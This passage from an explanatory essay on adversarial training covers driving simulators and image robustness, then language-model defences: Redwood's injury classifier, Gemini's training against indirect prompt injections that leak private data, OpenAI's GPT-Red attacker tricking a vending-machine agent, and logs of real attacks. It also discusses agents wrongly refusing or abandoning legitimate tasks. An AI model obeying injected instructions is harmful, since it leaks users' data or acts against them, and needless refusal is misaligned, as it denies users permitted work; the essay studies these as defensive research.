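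A fixed collection of dangerous scenes also becomes less useful as the driving system improves. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which keeps updating the adversary during training. It starts with scenes from real driving logs and a traffic model that has learned from such logs how vehicles usually move. It then repeats four steps:

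1. The traffic model proposes several possible paths for another vehicle.
2. ADV-0 estimates how well the driving system would do against each path by comparing the path with the system's recent drives. This avoids running a full simulation for every proposal.
3. It picks a path, favouring those that would make the system do badly, and the driving system practises against it in a simulator.
4. It updates the traffic model to make harmful paths more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

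The ideal adversary would choose path Y in scene X with probability

P(Y | X) ∝ P₀(Y | X) · exp(−J(Y)/τ)

where P₀ is the original traffic model's probability for the path and J is the driving system's expected total reward. The temperature τ controls how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths. Suppose another car stays in its lane with probability 99% and cuts in with probability 1%, and the system's expected rewards are 50 and 40. With τ = 2, the chance of a cut-in rises to 60%. A path that the traffic model considers impossible stays impossible.

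The reward covers progress and comfort as well as safety, so the adversary can also find failures such as stalling at a junction. The researchers compared ADV-0 with training on replayed logs and with CAT, an earlier adversarial method. These crash rates are averages over six reinforcement learning algorithms:

| Test scenes | Trained on replayed logs | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
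| Replayed logs | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| Made by ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| Made by CAT | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Made by SAGE, another adversary | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| Made by a rule-based adversary | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

Unlike pixel-based training in the robot experiments, ADV-0 improved performance in ordinary conditions as well as under attack. It also helped on scenes from adversaries not used in training.

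The researchers then searched held-out real logs for risky or unusual events, such as moments when two vehicles were less than 0.4 seconds from colliding, and replayed them in the simulator with other cars that could react. The near-miss rate was 63% after ADV-0 training, 83% after CAT and 90% after training on replayed logs. The share of time in which only very hard braking could prevent a collision was 34% after ADV-0 training, compared with 70% after replay training.

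This is encouraging evidence of transfer to real traffic patterns, although the tests didn't include real cameras or roads. A near miss means dangerous closeness without a collision, so a system could lower its near-miss rate by crashing more often. ADV-0 probably didn't do this, because it crashed less in the other tests. The event categories were also less rare than "long-tail" suggests, since each made up 3.2% to 7.4% of the scenes.

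The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee:

reward in reality ≥ reward against the adversary − (√2 · γ · V / (1 − γ)) · √D

Here V is the highest possible total reward, γ is how much the system values the next moment's reward relative to the present one, and D measures how far the adversary has moved from the original traffic model. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, and D is only 0.01, the subtracted term is 14 times V. The formula then guarantees nothing useful, so the evidence for ADV-0 has to come from the experiments.

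### Learning what fog does to an image

The same idea can work for weather. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes training with learned models of natural variation. Instead of adding a small change to each pixel, developers train a generator G on real images from different conditions. Given a clear photograph x and a short list of settings δ, it produces a version of the photograph in other conditions. Training then looks for

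min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δ of L(θ, G(xᵢ, δ), yᵢ) ]

This is the usual adversarial objective with G(x, δ) in place of x + δ. For the road-sign classifier, δ might control the thickness and colour of the fog. The search would find the fog that raises the classifier's loss the most for each sign. It could change many pixels by far more than 8 and still produce an image that resembles a real photograph.

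Robey tested the approach on road signs, among other data, and tried applying a generator trained on one dataset to another. That would help developers who have foggy photographs from one country but not another. In related work on new domains, Robey trained generators on the hospital slides from WILDS to learn how the slides' appearance varies between laboratories.

A generator can also damage the training data by blurring a speed limit from 30 into 80, or hiding the sign, while the label stays the same. Since the search picks images with a high loss, it will tend to select these mislabeled images. Developers should have people check a sample of the selected images as well as random ones.

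### Whether these methods are still a rival to real data

The more realistic an adversarial search is, the more it depends on real data. ADV-0 needs driving logs for its starting scenes and traffic model, a fog generator needs photographs of fog, and the bird researchers needed field recordings to choose a budget. These methods are better seen as ways to get more out of real data than as replacements for it.

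Adversarial training can still supply examples that are hard to collect. A fleet may record very few cars cutting in at high speed, and nobody can safely stage thousands of them. ADV-0 can create many variations and direct training towards the ones that the current system handles badly. But it can't be relied on for events that its traffic model has never learned to represent, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. The ADV-0 paper acknowledges that its guarantee applies only to events that the traffic model treats as plausible.

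The ADV-0 experiments also don't compare training on generated dangerous events with training on more real ones, the comparison that would matter most to a company with a large fleet. The replay-trained systems learned from ordinary logs, not from a collection enriched with real dangerous events. The road-sign developers could run a small version of this comparison by training one classifier on 5,000 real foggy images and another on 1,000 of those plus generated ones, then testing both on the same held-out photographs of real fog.

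## Adversarial training of language models against deliberate attacks

A random sample of ordinary conversations contains few deliberate attacks, and so does deployment simulation, which replays such conversations. If people are trying to make a language model fail, its developers also have to search for inputs those people might use. Small pixel changes don't work on text, so the attackers in this research are usually people or other language models.

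### Redwood Research's injury classifier

An early attempt came from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a system that would continue a story without ever injuring a character. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A classifier scored the new sentence, and the system kept generating replacements until the classifier accepted one. The researchers used injury to stand in for a catastrophe that an AI system must never cause, partly because non-experts can recognise an injury.

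They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then added examples from three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages that they believed described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these, which gave another 12,514 passages.
- Contractors edited existing descriptions of injuries with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 passages.

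Other people checked the labels. The researchers then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one new failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 new injurious examples. With two misses, the Wilson interval for the miss rate is 0.02% to 0.30%, so even a large improvement could have gone unnoticed.

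Every version also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. A chatbot that refused that share of harmless requests would be of little use, but the story system could draw another sentence, so the rejections hardly affected the stories. Readers rated the filtered text about as highly as the unfiltered text.

An earlier version of Ziegler and colleagues' paper reported that the filter reduced the share of completions containing injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003% before adversarial training, and to 0.002% after it, with large error bars. So nearly all the improvement on ordinary inputs came from ordinary training and a very strict threshold. As in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, examples written to fool a model helped mainly against other examples of that kind.

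### How Redwood revised its account

A few months later, the paper's first author wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022) that the tone of Redwood's original blog post had been "too positive". The project had aimed for a system with no detectable failures, but some still appeared in random samples. A colleague using the rewriting tool also took only about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, which was low enough to pass.

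One reason was that the contractors were instructed to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to something violent that had happened the day before, so the classifier had little chance to learn from blatant failures.

The researchers also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could repeat tricks that worked. Ziegler suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of these attacks, not from understanding injuries better. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new weaknesses, as seems to have happened in the twenty-round experiment with statements about ten paragraphs.

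The doubled search times are therefore evidence of better resistance to the contractors' methods, but only weak evidence of better resistance to other attackers' methods. Ziegler doesn't think the project proves that adversarial training can't work, since different training choices might have given better results.

### Training Gemini to ignore hidden instructions

An attacker can plant instructions in emails or web pages that an agent may read. Researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, the attack comes from the user. One kind is a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get content the model's developers trained it to refuse.

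Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models against hidden instructions. In their main tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event. The retrieved text tells the model to send the user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The attacker can't see that data in advance and wants a single text x that works on many users:

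x* = arg max over x of E[ S( M(u, d, x) ) ]

Here u is a user's request, d is the private data, and M(u, d, x) is the model's output. S is 1 if the output correctly calls the function that leaks the data and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over users. The researchers approximated this by optimising x on invented users and testing it on 500 others. Finding a highly successful attack against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences cost less than $10.

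To train Gemini 2.5, they prepared a dataset in three steps:

1. They created varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data.
2. They used automated attacks to generate thousands of texts that made the model obey the attacker.
3. For each successful attack, they generated a safe answer by adding a warning to the prompt. A filter kept only answers that did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker.

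They then trained the model to give the safe answers without the warning, and also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

A test with old attacks made the result look excellent. On a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran the attack algorithms again, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself:

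| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average success rate fell from about 89% to 42%, a substantial improvement but far less than the old attacks suggested. The training data included the email function but not the calendar one, and protection carried over to the calendar against two of the methods but hardly at all against TAP. The training data also came from these same attack methods, so the table can't show how the model would handle a different one. It also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was more capable than Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues think this greater capability may have made the model easier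 to attack in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions well can also follow an attacker's.

Other defences can help. When Shi and colleagues put a warning about private data after the retrieved text, TAP's success rate in the calendar test was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning could also stop the model from sharing data when the user wants it to. The researchers conclude that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient.

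They found no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' preferences. This is good evidence that adversarial training need not damage a language model as badly as it damaged the robot controllers. But a preference ranking is a poor test of whether a model wrongly refuses requests, because few of its users will make a legitimate request that resembles an attack, such as asking the model to forward a passport number to a travel agent.

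### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has put much more computation into the search for attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a language model trained to attack other models in what they call the largest documented safety training run. It covers both kinds of prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. The attacker and a varied group of defenders train together:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as one search result. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a password.
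2. The attacker writes a text, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that goes beyond what a real outsider could do, and the attacker gets no reward for it.
4. The defender meets the final attack partway through its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

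The reward for finishing the task matters because a defender could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to do anything. Training against several defenders keeps the attacker from learning only one model's quirks. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, go further by keeping old versions of both the attacker and the defender as opponents, so neither trains only against the other's latest version. According to Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, training both sides together can be difficult because it requires optimising several properties of each at once.

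OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that its attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier red-teaming contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of this lead may come from GPT-Red's training against the target. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could query the target.

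GPT-Red's attacks also worked on a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first tested them on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of direct attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that hidden instructions that reached the model through tools and external content succeeded more often than direct ones.

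These are large improvements, but the test favours Sol. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6, so Sol could adapt to GPT-Red's style of attack, while GPT-Red had no further training against Sol. GPT-Red could still revise an attack after seeing Sol's response, which makes this a harder test than a fixed list of old attacks. A new attacker trained against Sol would be a harder test still, and the Gemini results show how much a fresh search for attacks can change the outcome.

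A success rate per attempt can also understate what a persistent attacker can do. According to VentureBeat, a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026 reports that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. The much slower rise suggests that some situations are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt, so developers should report both the number of attempts and the share of situations in which at least one succeeded.

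### The cost in refused requests

OpenAI says that it tested GPT-5.6 for wrongly refused requests as well as general ability, and that normal capabilities were unaffected. This suggests that the model didn't become safer just by doing less. The claim would be easier to judge if OpenAI reported the rate of wrongly refused requests next to each attack success rate.

Even a low rate of false alarms can matter because attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and an agent wrongly stops work on 0.1% of the others. The agent would abandon about ten legitimate tasks for every attack it encounters. That may be acceptable when an attack could empty a bank account, but not when the agent is only summarising news.

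To measure this problem, developers need ordinary inputs that look suspicious, such as a genuine email from a colleague asking for a file, or a security manual that quotes an attack. A random sample of real conversations will contain some, and developers can search for more, as they would for snow-covered signs.

### Does this repeat the mistakes of image research?

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, warned AI safety researchers that image researchers had made very limited progress after more than 9,000 papers, and that many published defences didn't work. This was even though image researchers had a precise goal, to keep the right label after a small change, and could check a defence simply by following the gradient.

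Carlini's example was a defence from a leading security conference. The inventors' own attack appeared to raise the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 100%. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defences had improved, but accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levelled off in the four years after AutoAttack appeared in 2020.

Carlini expects language models to be harder. No one has a mathematical function that is 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Text also comes in separate words, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in the usual way. Researchers may therefore publish defences that nobody can properly check.

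*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case in more detail. Some tests combine different harms into one score, so a model can appear easy to attack just because its developers never told it to avoid copying existing text. Automatic attacks were weaker than attacks by skilled people, so they could make a model look more robust than it was. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. The paper recommends studying smaller problems with measurable goals on open models, and invites other researchers to challenge its position.

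When asked whether text might be easier to defend than images because it has far fewer possible inputs, Carlini agreed that it might, but said that evaluation would still be harder. Carlini could find out within two days whether a new image defence worked, but didn't think anyone could do that for a language model.

Research on hidden instructions partly answers the objection about vague goals. In the Gemini tests, an attack succeeds only if the model passes the private data to a particular function, which a program can check. This is close to the kind of smaller problem that Schwinn and colleagues recommend. This approach helps less with jailbreaks, where someone still has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

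GPT-Red is a good answer to the complaint that automatic attacks are weak, since it did far better than the human red-teamers. But OpenAI keeps it private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't use it to check OpenAI's results or compare other defences.

*SecPO* (2026) combines adversarial training with a new loss function. Its code, training data and model weights are public, which makes it easier to reproduce. The highest success rate among three adaptive attacks was 13.3% against its model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defended model. The SecPO model also resisted adaptive attacks hidden in images, even though its training hadn't targeted them.

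The result for Meta-SecAlign also supports the critics, because stronger attacks have broken this defence too. SecPO could also fail against stronger attacks, but it has been released, so other people can test it. The criticism therefore remains convincing for any defence that its developers have tested only on fixed attacks, and for private systems that outsiders can't examine. It is less convincing as a prediction that training can't make attacks harder, since attack success rates have fallen even in tests with adaptive attackers.

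### Logs of real attacks

Records of real attacks contain unaltered inputs from actual use, like a real-world test set, but people chose those inputs to make the model fail, as in an adversarial search.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for new weaknesses in the company's browser agent. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. When the company sees outsiders using a new technique, it can also imitate that technique in this process. OpenAI still doubts that anyone will ever completely solve prompt injection, which it compares to online scams.

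Developers can use logs to correct their ideas about what attackers do. Early prompt injections could be as simple as a direct command added to a Wikipedia page. OpenAI has found that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which the attacker misleads the target with a plausible story. A test containing only simple commands would not cover these attacks.

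Developers can also use logs to see which tools attackers target and how often they attack. That frequency is the share a in Goodfellow's formula for weighing errors on ordinary inputs against errors under attack. If a new model fails on an attack that its predecessor resisted, the developers know that something has got worse.

Past attacks can't show how often future ones will succeed, because attackers respond to the model they face. Let A(old) be the mix of attacks that people sent to the old model, and A(new) the mix they will send to its replacement. A test on logged attacks measures

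P( new model fails | attack from A(old) )

but the developers want to know

P( new model fails | attack from A(new) )

For the road-sign classifier, the equivalent difference is usually small, because fog doesn't get thicker when the classifier improves. With attackers, it can be very large. Suppose a log contains 1,000 attacks that worked on the old model, and 20 of them still work on the new one. The test gives a failure rate of 2%, but attackers will soon notice which 20 work and stop sending the other 980. Their success rate could then be close to 100%, even without any new attacks.

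Like ImageNet-A, this log is biased against the model whose failures it collects, so developers should include unsuccessful attempts. The log will also miss attacks that succeeded without anyone noticing, and this gap is harder to fill. Developers may therefore end up testing mainly on attacks their monitors already catch.

A long record of failed attacks is also weak reassurance. Commenting on 6,000 failed attempts, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks the laboratories' training does make prompt injection much harder. He still advises against deploying a system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, since someone more sophisticated might get through. If none of 6,000 independent attempts succeeded, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.05% on the chance of success per attempt. That limit applies only to similar attempts, and these may not have been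 independent, since many may have come from the same few people trying small variations.

Wallace and colleagues warn that collections of real attacks and human red-teaming are small, so a model trained on them can quickly learn their particular patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Ziegler suspected the same problem in the injury classifier.

Developers can get a more realistic result by splitting the log by date. They might train on attacks recorded before June and test on those from June onwards, keeping all variations of one attack on the same side of the split. The later attacks will include some responses to earlier defences, but none to the new model. To find out how the new model handles attacks adapted to it, developers have to attack it themselves before release and keep recording what outsiders try afterwards.
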